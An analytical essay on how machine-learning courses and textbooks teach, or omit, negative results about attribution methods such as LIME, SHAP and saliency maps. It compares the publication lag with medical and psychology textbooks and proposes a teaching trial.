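Most of the 54 slides in *AI Ethics* (Guestrin, 2022), a lecture for Stanford's large machine-learning course CS229, cover LIME, which Guestrin co-invented, and later methods from the same group. The last slide lists typical problems of explanation methods: they are too simplistic, unstable, not causal and not focused on what the task requires. Guestrin names none of the four families of results, so the students hear at most a caveat.

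The failures that Guestrin does teach are failures of models, which give students good reasons to want explanations but don't teach them to doubt one. The text classifier that relied on message headers got only 57% of recent posts right. Another model, which answers questions about pictures, correctly said that a moustache in one photograph was made of bananas. It then answered "banana" when asked what the ground was made of and what the picture was of.

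Guestrin probably knew about the critical work. He credits one of his pictures to a 2020 tutorial by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh. Adebayo had led the sanity checks, and Singh, who invented LIME with Guestrin and Ribeiro, also worked on the attack with Slack and colleagues.

*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a chapter of online course notes, has a short section on the sanity checks. Bau explains that scrambling the top layers left the maps nearly unchanged, and he therefore recommends Grad-CAM, whose maps do change. But he attributes the failure to gradient-based methods in general, which would wrongly include the plain gradient. In the accompanying notebook, students try several methods on images of their choice but don't run the scrambling test that his recommendation depends on.

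*Black-box Model Interpretation* (Silva, 2025), a set of slides for a course at New York University, covers the attack on SHAP on part of one slide and gets the mechanism wrong. According to Silva, the dishonest developer adds decoy features and manipulates the background data with which SHAP compares each person. Slack and colleagues didn't need to manipulate the background data, because their model detects the unrealistic records that SHAP creates. Silva explains those records very well a few slides later, using the example of a two-metre-tall person who weighs 10 kilograms, but doesn't connect them to the attack. In the closing comparison of methods, Silva lists computing time as the key limitation of SHAP.

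Silva explains the limits of SHAP scores better. In one example, a model predicts a poor corn harvest, SHAP gives fertiliser a positive score, and the farmer asks whether to use more. The farmer can't tell from the score. Silva is teaching the practical consequence of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, but not the theorem itself. Silva also warns that a SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if one retrained the model without the feature, a misreading that readers could easily take from the Cambridge formula.

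The slides contain another failure, which Silva doesn't discuss. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score should equal its weight times its distance from the average. Silva's code checks this for one wine, and the check fails for all 11 features. For volatile acidity, the formula gives about −0.02 and the software gives +0.003, so even the signs differ. The formula is right, but the software probably compared the wine with a sample of the training data, whose averages differ slightly from those of the full set. Students could learn from this how much a small score depends on the baseline.

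### Exercises where something breaks

Stanford University's *Homework 2* (2021) has students produce some of the failures themselves. It is from a course on trustworthy machine learning, with lectures by Datta and Mitchell (*Explanations*, 2021). In one exercise, students fit a LIME-style line to the same function with widths of 1, 10 and 100, and report whether the feature's effect looks positive, negative or neutral each time. Another asks what can go wrong when SHAP queries a model about inputs outside the data.

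A third exercise exposes an odd result with pencil and paper. The model multiplies its features together, and each feature varies independently around an average of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is zero. All the credit therefore goes to whichever feature joins last, and since each is equally likely to be last, each of d features gets

φᵢ = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d) / d.

The two features have inputs of 1 and 10, but both get a score of 5. Students then have to say in the homework whether this matches their intuition.

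Kris Sankaran's course notes from April 2026, *Saliency Maps*, come closest to making the sanity checks the central lesson. He first states that a map should reflect the trained model and not just the image, then introduces the methods. He presents the randomisation tests as negative controls, which are experiments set up so that there is nothing to find. Students get pseudocode for both tests, exercises, and code that runs the first test on a photograph of a cockatoo.

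Sankaran explains the photograph with Integrated Gradients and randomises a ResNet-18 network from the top down. The rank correlation with the original map falls from 1 to 0.55 after the first step, which he describes as dropping off. The more interesting result is that it then stays between 0.50 and 0.53, however many more layers he randomises. One likely reason is that his code ignores the signs of the scores, and Integrated Gradients does badly on that version of the test. The software also multiplies by the difference between image and baseline by default, which keeps the outline visible. His formula leaves out this step, so a student who worked only from the formula couldn't explain the plateau.

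### Do researchers teach their own results best?

The courses seem to differ because failures get the most attention where the people who discovered them teach. The table compares what the teachers had published with what their students do.

| Course material | Teachers' connection to the research | What students do with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | Lakkaraju co-wrote the attack and the disagreement study | Read the papers |
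| SLDS LMU | Several lecturers co-wrote the pitfalls paper | Hear about it in detail |
| University of Cambridge | None of the four families | One presents a paper, others ask questions |
| Guestrin | Co-invented LIME | Hear a list of limitations |
| Bau | None of the four families | Hear about it, then try the methods |
| Silva | None of the four families | Hear about it |
| Stanford University | Datta co-invented a method related to SHAP | Produce it in exercises |
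| Sankaran | None of the four families | Reproduce it in code |

Lakkaraju's slides support the idea, since they give her own attack more than twice as much space as the sanity checks. Guestrin fits a variant of it, in which inventors teach their inventions. But Sankaran covers the sanity checks most thoroughly, and he had no part in them. None of the six people who wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* teaches any of these courses, yet most of the courses cover it. It also reached students early without their help, when Sanchit Sinha presented it to a reading group in January 2020.

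*Evaluating XAI* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a University of Washington lecture, is the clearest counterexample to the variant. The whole lecture is about testing explanations, and Lee is a co-author of SHAP. Covert and Lee start with the sanity checks and conclude that failing them "is not okay", though many methods will pass. They cite the attack on SHAP in a single line, but they openly discuss a subtler problem with comparisons that favour SHAP. If a test removes features by setting them to zero, the version of SHAP that also uses zeros beats the version that draws values from the data. The homework covers image explanations and the metrics for judging them.

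Authorship therefore seems to affect which failure gets the most slides, but it is a poor guide to how well a course teaches failures. The subject of the lecture may matter more. Covert and Lee planned a session on evaluation, and Sankaran began with a requirement that methods could fail to meet, so both lectures had an obvious place for negative results. Guestrin planned a survey of methods, and the limitations came on the last slide. Assessment could matter too. Garreau (2024), in *Explainable AI*, tells students in Würzburg that the written exam will cover limitations as well as definitions and pseudocode, which gives them a reason to learn the limitations regardless of who discovered them.

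## How long do negative results take to reach teaching material?

The OVGU AI Lab at the University of Magdeburg put *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on the reading list of its deep learning course in 2019, at most 14 months after the paper appeared. It did not reach printed books until 2022. The table gives the earliest dated appearance of each family of results in the courses and books compared, with the lag in months.

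| Family | First public version | Course or seminar | Web text | Printed book | Revision that raised the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks | October 2018 | OVGU AI Lab, 2019: 3–14 | Molnar, March 2022: at most 41 | Thampi; Munn and Pitman, 2022: 39–50 | OVGU AI Lab, winter 2020 |
| Adversarial fooling | November 2019 | Covert and Lee, 2022: 26–37 | Molnar, March 2025: at most 64 | None known | None known |
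| Disagreement | February 2022 | Harvard University, spring 2023: 11–15 | None known | None known | None known |
| Impossibility theorems | May 2022 | None known | None known | None known | None known |

A textbook may cover a result even where "none known" is given. For example, the 2023 book by Hall, Curtis and Pandey has a section on the robustness of post hoc explanations and may well cover the attack on LIME and SHAP. Molnar's own pictures of conflicting saliency maps don't count as coverage of the disagreement study, because he didn't take them from it.

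Each lag is the number of calendar months between the two publication dates. Munn and Pitman's book gives only the year 2022, so its lag for the sanity checks, dated October 2018, is between 39 months (if the book came out in January) and 50 months (if it came out in December).

Molnar's warning that SHAP can hide biases is harder to date. The third edition certainly contains it, which gives a lag of 64 months, from November 2019 to March 2025. The second edition's web page has nearly the same sentences, but Molnar kept editing that page after March 2022. If the sentences were already there in that month, the lag is at most 28 months, which is at least three years shorter.

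Edition dates make teaching look slower than it was, since an author may have written the passage long before the edition appeared. Course dates have a similar bias, because most seminars leave no public record. At LMU Munich, statistics students normally give a talk and write a paper, which their supervisors grade and file away. The supervisors of the 2019 seminar on the limits of interpretation methods thought this wasteful and turned the papers into a web book.

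The lag can be very short in courses whose schedules survive. Yang's (2018) tentative syllabus for a Columbia seminar, *Robustness and Security in ML Systems*, scheduled the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues on fragile saliency maps for 26 February 2018, four months after the paper's first version.

Leaving out results that have not reached a book biases the figures the other way, toward shorter lags. Suppose three results reach a book after 10, 20 and 30 months, while two others are still missing after 60. The three that arrived average 20 months. Counting the missing two at 60 months each raises the average to 36, and the true average is higher still. The third edition of Molnar's book came out 37 months after Krishna and colleagues posted the disagreement study and 34 months after the theorem on recourse, but its bibliography lists neither, so both lags are longer than that by an unknown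 amount.

It is too early to fault any textbook for omitting the 2026 theorem by Caraker and colleagues, since the paper dates from May. Difficulty will not be a strong reason to omit it later, because the core proof is a four-line contradiction and the paper opens with a summary that needs no technical background.

### Arrival and revision

A textbook can add a result sooner than it adds later findings about that result. The sanity checks appeared in October 2018 and were in the second edition of Molnar's book 41 months later. Yona and Greenfeld published their critique of the checks in October 2021, but the third edition, which came out 41 months later in March 2025, did not include it.

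The critique matters for Molnar's passage, which mostly lists which methods passed and which failed. Yona and Greenfeld found that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on their redesigned tasks, so they saw no reason to prefer one over the other based on these checks. Molnar was aware of the debate, but he took the paper by Tomsett and colleagues to be the rebuttal.

Courses can revise faster than textbooks. The OVGU AI Lab's 2019 reading list described the sanity checks only as "a reminder that explanations can be misleading". By winter 2020, about a year after the first version of *When Explanations Lie* appeared, the lab had added that paper, in which Sixt and colleagues explain why many attribution methods fail. It probably helped that the lab only had to add a link, whereas Molnar would have had to rethink an argument.

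### Heart attacks and medical textbooks

Medicine has better measurements of this kind of delay. In *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (1992), Antman, Lau and colleagues collected randomised trials of treatments for heart attacks, along with review articles and all editions of general medical textbooks and manuals in English. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools the trials again each time a new one comes out, to show when the evidence became strong enough to act on. Two of them then read the reviews and textbooks to find what experts were recommending at the time.

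The best-known figure concerns thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, a history of the study behind the figure, 13 years passed between when trials could have shown that these drugs work and when more than half of the experts recommended them, even for specific groups of patients. The library also describes a case in which pooled trials put the odds of death about 22% lower with treatment. Seven years after the evidence reached that strength, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental.

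In 1976, pooled trials could have shown the benefit of antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming, but researchers didn't publish the first meta-analysis until 1980. Most reviewers recommended routine use from 1986. Only the six years after the meta-analysis are comparable to the lags in the table above, which start when a result becomes public.

Antman and colleagues also found that several experts kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or might do harm.

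The *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* became notorious for stating in 1987 that the benefit of thrombolytic drugs had not been established, five years after a systematic review had shown that they save lives. Iain Chalmers, a founder of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, described this to a House of Lords committee. In February 1995 *The Sunday Times* ran a front-page story about doctors "relying on outdated manuals", and the textbook's editors published a defence in *The Lancet*. Chalmers co-wrote the James Lind Library account with Drummond Rennie, the editor who had handled the study at the medical journal *JAMA*, so neither is a neutral witness, but the figures come from the study.

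The 13-year lag in medicine and the 14-month lag in interpretability aren't directly comparable, because Antman and colleagues measured when half of the experts had caught up, while the table records the first text to mention a result. By the medical measure, the lag for the sanity checks could still reach 13 years, since that period doesn't end until October 2031. The thrombolytic result was also positive, so an author could add the new drug to a list of treatments without changing the rest of the chapter. A theorem about what can't be inferred from SHAP scores may require changes to the advice throughout a chapter on SHAP.

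### Psychology and the critique that doesn't arrive

The Stanford prison experiment is a closer parallel to the gap between when a negative result arrives and when teaching material is revised. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo had 24 students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and he ended the experiment after six days because guards had become abusive. He concluded that a situation can turn ordinary people cruel. Critics replied that he had given the guards clear guidance about how to behave, and that only a third of them had been abusive.

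Richard Griggs checked 13 introductory textbooks for *Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks* (2014). Eleven discussed the experiment, and only six of those mentioned any criticism. Dolan (2014), in *Intro to psychology textbooks gloss over criticisms of Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment*, reports that even those six included very little. Some of the criticism, including the point about the proportion of abusive guards, dates from 1973, so the other five textbooks still omitted it about forty years later.

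Christopher Ferguson and colleagues examined a broader sample of 24 leading American textbooks in a study published in print in 2018. Jarrett (2016) reports in *Introductory psychology textbooks accused of spreading myths and liberal-leaning bias* that at least half of the books gave a one-sided account of research on media violence, and at least half did so for stereotype threat, the idea that fear of confirming a stereotype makes people perform worse. About a third did so for multiple intelligences. Nearly three quarters did not challenge popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

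These percentages describe the editions available in 2012, so they don't measure how long a result takes to reach textbooks. Ferguson and colleagues also chose the topics themselves and acknowledged that the choice was far from random, so the percentages may reflect the topics as much as the books.

Ferguson and Jeffrey Brown later repeated the exercise with a better way of choosing topics. They asked 393 professors which subjects textbooks cover badly, got 34 replies and settled on 11 topics (Dolan, 2026, *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*). Two raters scored 16 textbooks in 2018 and 18 in 2023. Coverage of video game violence improved, while coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity became more biased. In their abstract, which Stewart-Williams reprints in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, they note that the debate over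 these errors had already gone on for about a decade.

The 2023 books were also more likely to leave a problem topic out than to correct it. Interpretability textbooks could do the same with attribution methods. The four-step scale would not detect this, because a book that drops saliency maps gets no grade on the sanity checks instead of a low one. Cambridge's course may have lost its coverage of the sanity checks this way when it dropped its student talks.

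The comparison with psychology is limited. Some of the disputed topics in psychology are politically charged, so a rater and an author may disagree about what a fair account is. Introductory psychology books also cover hundreds of topics, and their authors can't follow the literature on all of them, whereas someone who writes a whole book about interpretability has less excuse for missing relevant work.

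*Failing Grade* avoids the political problem because it concerns a calculation. It examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that define or explain statistical significance do so incorrectly. Most of the errors fit the belief that a p-value of 0.04 means a 4% chance that the result is due to luck. It means that, if there were no effect, data at least this extreme would turn up 4% of the time. Reading "income +0.5" as advice to earn more is the same sort of mistake, since the reader takes a correct number as the answer to a different question. The correct definition of a p-value is decades older than these textbooks, so a delay in it reaching their writers doesn't explain the errors.

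### What causes the delay?

The most obvious possible cause of delay is the time between editions. Griggs puts the usual cycle for introductory psychology textbooks at three years. If results appear evenly through the cycle, they wait 18 months on average for the next edition, and at most three years, plus production time. Hall and Gill's guide fits this explanation well, since it was current when it came out, slightly too early to cover the attack by Slack and colleagues.

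But a new edition only gives an author the chance to revise. James Kalat's *Introduction to Psychology* went through nine editions between 1993 and 2010, about one every two years, and he still complained to the Association for Psychological Science of "the inertia of introductory textbooks". Molnar can change his web book at any time. The edition cycle can explain why a result takes about three years to appear, but not why the passage on the sanity checks kept its mistake through a new edition.

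A lack of space doesn't explain much either. In *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, Griggs and Whitehead (2015) looked at how social psychology textbooks treat another famous study, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. The Psychologist notes that textbooks had given the study more pages over time, so they had room for the criticisms. Griggs and Whitehead wonder whether textbook authors fear that criticism would spoil a compelling story. Molnar also had room, since he added four chapters to the third edition.

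It is hard to rule out that teachers omit negative results because they don't know about them, but a reading list is poor evidence of this. Julius Adebayo helped teach the session on explaining predictions in MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020), a short practical course. The session's readings include SmoothGrad but not "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". Adebayo was the lead author of the omitted paper, so he knew about it, and he may have discussed it in class.

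Many books have one chapter per method, which better explains some of the gaps. The sanity checks fit into a chapter on saliency maps, and the attack fits into the lists of limitations for LIME and SHAP. Disagreement between methods doesn't belong in any single method's chapter, though Harvard's week on pitfalls included an optional reading on it.

If this explanation is right, chapters on SHAP should include the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, since SHAP is one of its two main examples. Molnar's chapter doesn't include it, but the theorem was only 27 months old when his third edition came out, so age may be the whole reason. Results about several methods at once also tend to be newer, and four families are too few to separate the effect of age from the effect of covering several methods.

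Textbook authors seem to notice changes in software more reliably than criticism. When Molnar revised his SHAP chapter, he updated its account of the Python package but left the warning about hidden bias almost unchanged. Readers who run the package will notice if the book describes an old version, but they won't learn from running it that the warning doesn't explain how the bias can be hidden. Slack and colleagues also published code for their attack, so available code isn't enough unless people are using it.

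Unsettled disputes might also make authors wait to cover a negative result. Griggs suggests that some textbook writers may have found Zimbardo's rebuttals convincing. Yet the sanity checks reached more courses than any other result in the table, even though they have drawn the most published objections. Disputes may delay revisions to existing coverage more than they delay a result's first mention. An author who, like Molnar, tells readers to wait for more research has little reason to rewrite the page now.

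## Should a textbook present these results as caveats or as its central lesson?

Molnar teaches LIME and SHAP despite their long lists of limitations because he thinks an imperfect explanation can still do more good than none. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he recalls a statistician who added requirements to every proposed analysis until he was only listing problems nobody could solve. Molnar calls the same habit in interpretability "explainability perfectionism", which means refusing to use a method until someone has fully defined what it measures.

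Molnar compares attribution methods to a toaster. He once touched the heating element with a spoon, got a shock and blew the fuse, and he still thinks toasters do more good than harm. Likewise, a constructed case in which SHAP misleads shows that the failure is possible, but is weak evidence of how often it happens. Molnar would give up a method that did more harm than good, but he doubts that anyone can measure this, since it would take a representative sample of all the method's real uses and a way to score success.

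The argument works well against overreading a theorem about the worst possible model, or Slack and colleagues' attack, which needs a dishonest developer. It is weaker against failures in ordinary models, such as Guided Backpropagation giving nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in a standard image network. The toaster's failure was also obvious at once, while a misleading SHAP score looks just like a good one, so users don't learn from their mistakes.

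### What the linear example shows

Molnar's best evidence that SHAP is "well connected with what the model actually does" comes from linear regression. If an analyst plots a feature's SHAP scores against its values across the dataset, the points form a line whose slope is the feature's weight. For a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, the points trace that feature's curve.

Bilodeau and colleagues agree about linear models, which they exclude from their theorem because most attribution methods describe them correctly. The additive case looks more like a contradiction. Banks A and B in the earlier example score applicants by income alone, so their models are additive, yet an applicant who earns 50 gets an attribution of +0.5 at both banks, although a raise would help at A and hurt at B. The plot shows this difference because it covers several incomes. Applicants who earn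 40, 50 and 60 get +0.3, +0.5 and +0.7 at bank A, and +0.7, +0.5 and +0.3 at bank B.

So Molnar defends a plot of many people's scores, while Bilodeau and colleagues criticize conclusions drawn from one person's scores. An analyst can make that plot, but Ana gets only her own scores. Molnar also acknowledges that interpretation gets harder when features interact, as Ana's income and debt do.

### Two arguments for a central lesson

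The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. According to *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), her reason is that post hoc explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does. Kaestner's Carnegie Mellon course slides, *Interpretability and Explainability*, list Rudin's article or an interview with her as required reading and Molnar's book as supplementary.

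Kaestner reproduces one of Rudin's readable models, which predicts whether the police will arrest someone again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A 19-year-old man can see that his age and sex decided the prediction, and can object. Kaestner's notes also cover explaining a black box by fitting a simple model to it, and there he asks why one wouldn't use the simple model to begin with.

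Readable models have problems of their own. Kaestner warns that small changes in the training data can change a decision tree, and he shows a linear formula with too many terms to be readable. Choosing a readable model may not reduce accuracy much, though. On a table of census data, Kaur and colleagues' readable model was right 90.7% of the time and their black box 90.4%, but one table can't show whether the same holds for images or text. Rudin's argument is also mostly about which models to build, so students who accept it will still encounter SHAP at work and need to know how to read it.

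Bilodeau and colleagues start from the user's task. For example, a user might want to know whether a model that reads X-rays relies on a watermark in the image. A textbook organised around such questions would have students remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. It would introduce SHAP as one possible way to answer a question, so students would immediately consider whether SHAP can answer it.

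The drawback is that people don't always know what to ask. Nobody debugging the classifier of posts about religion would have thought to ask about the word "Posting" before LIME highlighted it. Attribution is useful for finding such unexpected features, provided the user then checks them.

### Teaching each method with a test

A third position is to teach every method with an experiment that could show it failing. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a paper on course design, includes critical reflection on what each technique shows among its aims, and in the final project students use several techniques to argue for or against a model. This only partly meets the standard, because a student can reflect critically on a chart without discovering that it is wrong.

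A test is more demanding. After fitting LIME, students could halve and double the width of the neighbourhood and see which coefficients change sign. After computing SHAP scores, they could raise a feature slightly and see how the prediction changes before saying whether the feature raises or lowers it. These tests show students whether the method fails on the model they have, which avoids the argument about how common failures are in general. The tests can also mislead, as when random dots pass the randomisation check. They take time too, and the evidence on how people use these tools suggests that many would skip them.

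### What researchers conclude from the scores

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched business research for SHAP or LIME and found over 700 matching papers, 150 of which used one of the methods to explain a model. In 42% of the 150, or about 63 papers, researchers clearly drew conclusions about the data from scores that describe only the model. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. In one paper, for example, researchers claimed that SHAP offers guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer.

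Top journals did no better than the rest. They published 73% of the papers in the sample and 76% of those with clearly unsupported conclusions.

Such conclusions can be wrong because the model may have learned the wrong relationship or the explainer may misdescribe the model. Ragodos and colleagues demonstrate this with 5,000 simulated loan applicants and a known linear approval rule. A neural network predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy. For John, a married applicant with no missed payments, SHAP gave marriage the largest negative score and missed payments the largest positive one. Under the true rule, marriage helps slightly and credit score matters most.

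The score for missed payments may be correct, since the average applicant had about 12 and John had none. The score for marriage is harder to defend. Marriage helps, and John is married while only about half of the applicants are, so a correct account of the rule would give marriage a positive score.

Ragodos and colleagues also check whether each score has the same sign as the feature's true effect. Even a perfect SHAP score fails this check when someone's income is below average, because the score is negative even though more income helps. The researchers therefore attribute the poor results partly to a mismatch between the method and the question. They suggest dividing each score by the feature's difference from its average, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Combining SHAP with LIME was not effective. They recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses about the data, then testing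 them by other means.

The review can't show that textbook caveats failed, because nobody knows which textbooks these researchers had read. It also counts one kind of harm and no benefits, so it doesn't provide the weighing of harms against benefits that Molnar thinks is out of reach. But this mistake is more basic than any of the four families of negative results, so a book could explain all four very well and still not prevent it.

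### What data scientists see in the charts

Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts income, using either SHAP or the charts of an interpretable model. The researchers had chosen six common problems for the participants to find.

| Problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | Predictions jump at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
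| Old data | A model of 1994 incomes may not suit today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three labels all mean a federal employee | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Two columns record education and share the credit | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Working hours come in blocks of about 30 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty errors can't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

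Everyone in the initial study had a printed tutorial on the tool, and the 197 people with machine-learning experience in a follow-up survey also had access to one. Under 6% of those surveyed could accurately say what the score axis meant in a chart for one prediction, and about half got it completely wrong. Some participants saw scrambled charts that showed the least important features as the most important. They trusted the model less, but they were no less likely to call the explanation reasonable or the model ready for use. Overall, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready.

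This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on a caveat in the documentation, although the tutorials were written to describe the tools rather than warn about them. It also partly supports Rudin, because people read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

A later experiment weakens that support. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. Those given no ready-made charts got 59% right, compared with 42% for those with SHAP charts and 44% for those with charts from a readable model. Interactive tools did no better. People without the charts spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others spent three to five.

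The gap is partly a product of the design. Some of the wrong answers were meant to tempt people who glanced at a chart, and the group without charts was less exposed to these. That group also had some code and hints for producing explanations, so the study compared people who were given charts with people who had to make their own. Still, neither experience nor an accurate understanding of the tool protected people from quick, wrong answers, while sceptical people were more likely to answer correctly. If that holds generally, explaining clearly how SHAP fails won't be enough unless the textbook also gets readers to slow down. Exercises seem more likely to do that than a list of limitations.

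People can also misread an explanation that describes its model correctly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four types of faithful explanation and found that participants recognised what an explanation told them more easily than what it left open. It suggests stating the limits explicitly, which supports putting a caveat beside the chart as well as in the textbook. However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed, and notes that they sometimes improve decisions and reduce overreliance.

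### Do people overlook the caveats?

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) name Molnar's book among those that warn about correlated features, and say people often overlook such caveats in practice.

To show why the caveat matters, they generated data with 50 features and a known linear rule, trained four kinds of model, and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true ranking. When the features were independent, the rankings matched almost perfectly. When the features were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.2, the typical rank correlation with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of the 500 runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

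These figures combine errors in the explanations with errors in the model, because Cickovic and Serafino compare the rankings with the rule that generated the data. A correct explanation of a model that had learned the wrong weights would also score badly. The result is therefore not a failure rate for SHAP when an engineer wants to know what the model uses, but the combined error is the relevant measure for a bank that wants to know what drives defaults.

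They also mention the Apple Card, whose issuer appeared in 2019 to give women lower credit limits than similar men, although gender was not an input. An attribution method can't score an input the model doesn't receive. They recommend changing the inputs and watching the outputs, which would help with the correlated features, but finding a difference between men and women also requires data on gender.

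### A trial that would settle it

No known study has measured whether teaching students or data scientists about these limitations changes how they use attribution. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin studied a related question, how machine-learning literacy lessons affect laypeople's reliance on models. In the closest trial, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI system's predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a reliability score and a saliency map. One group learned beforehand that blurring or rotating a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction and the map.

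The warning made a small difference compared with an introduction without examples, and almost none compared with introductions that showed good or bad predictions. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more. In their analysis of how closely trust matched the system's performance, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation, and the introduction added about 3%. But the system's performance differed between the sets, so the same trust rating could match it more closely in one set than in another. For the ratings alone, the figures were nearly equal, at 6.4% and 5.4%. The trial measured trust in predictions, but a student could trust a model appropriately and still misread its SHAP scores.

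A better trial would randomly assign students to one of three equally long versions of a chapter on SHAP. The first would teach the method and end with caveats. The second would center on the two banks with identical scores but opposite effects. The third would teach the method together with a test that students run themselves.

A few weeks later, the researchers would give every student a model with known behaviour and ask for a short report, without mentioning limitations. The questions would include some that SHAP can answer, such as what separates an applicant from the average, and some that it can't, such as whether a raise would help. The researchers would count sound conclusions as well as unsupported ones, since otherwise a student who refused to conclude anything would get a perfect score.

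Suppose 42% of the students who read the caveats drew an unsupported conclusion, as in the business papers, and a better chapter cut that to 27%. About 155 students per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. A second test six months later would show whether the lesson lasted. If the students who read the better chapter made fewer unsupported claims only because they made fewer claims overall, Molnar would be right to worry about perfectionism.
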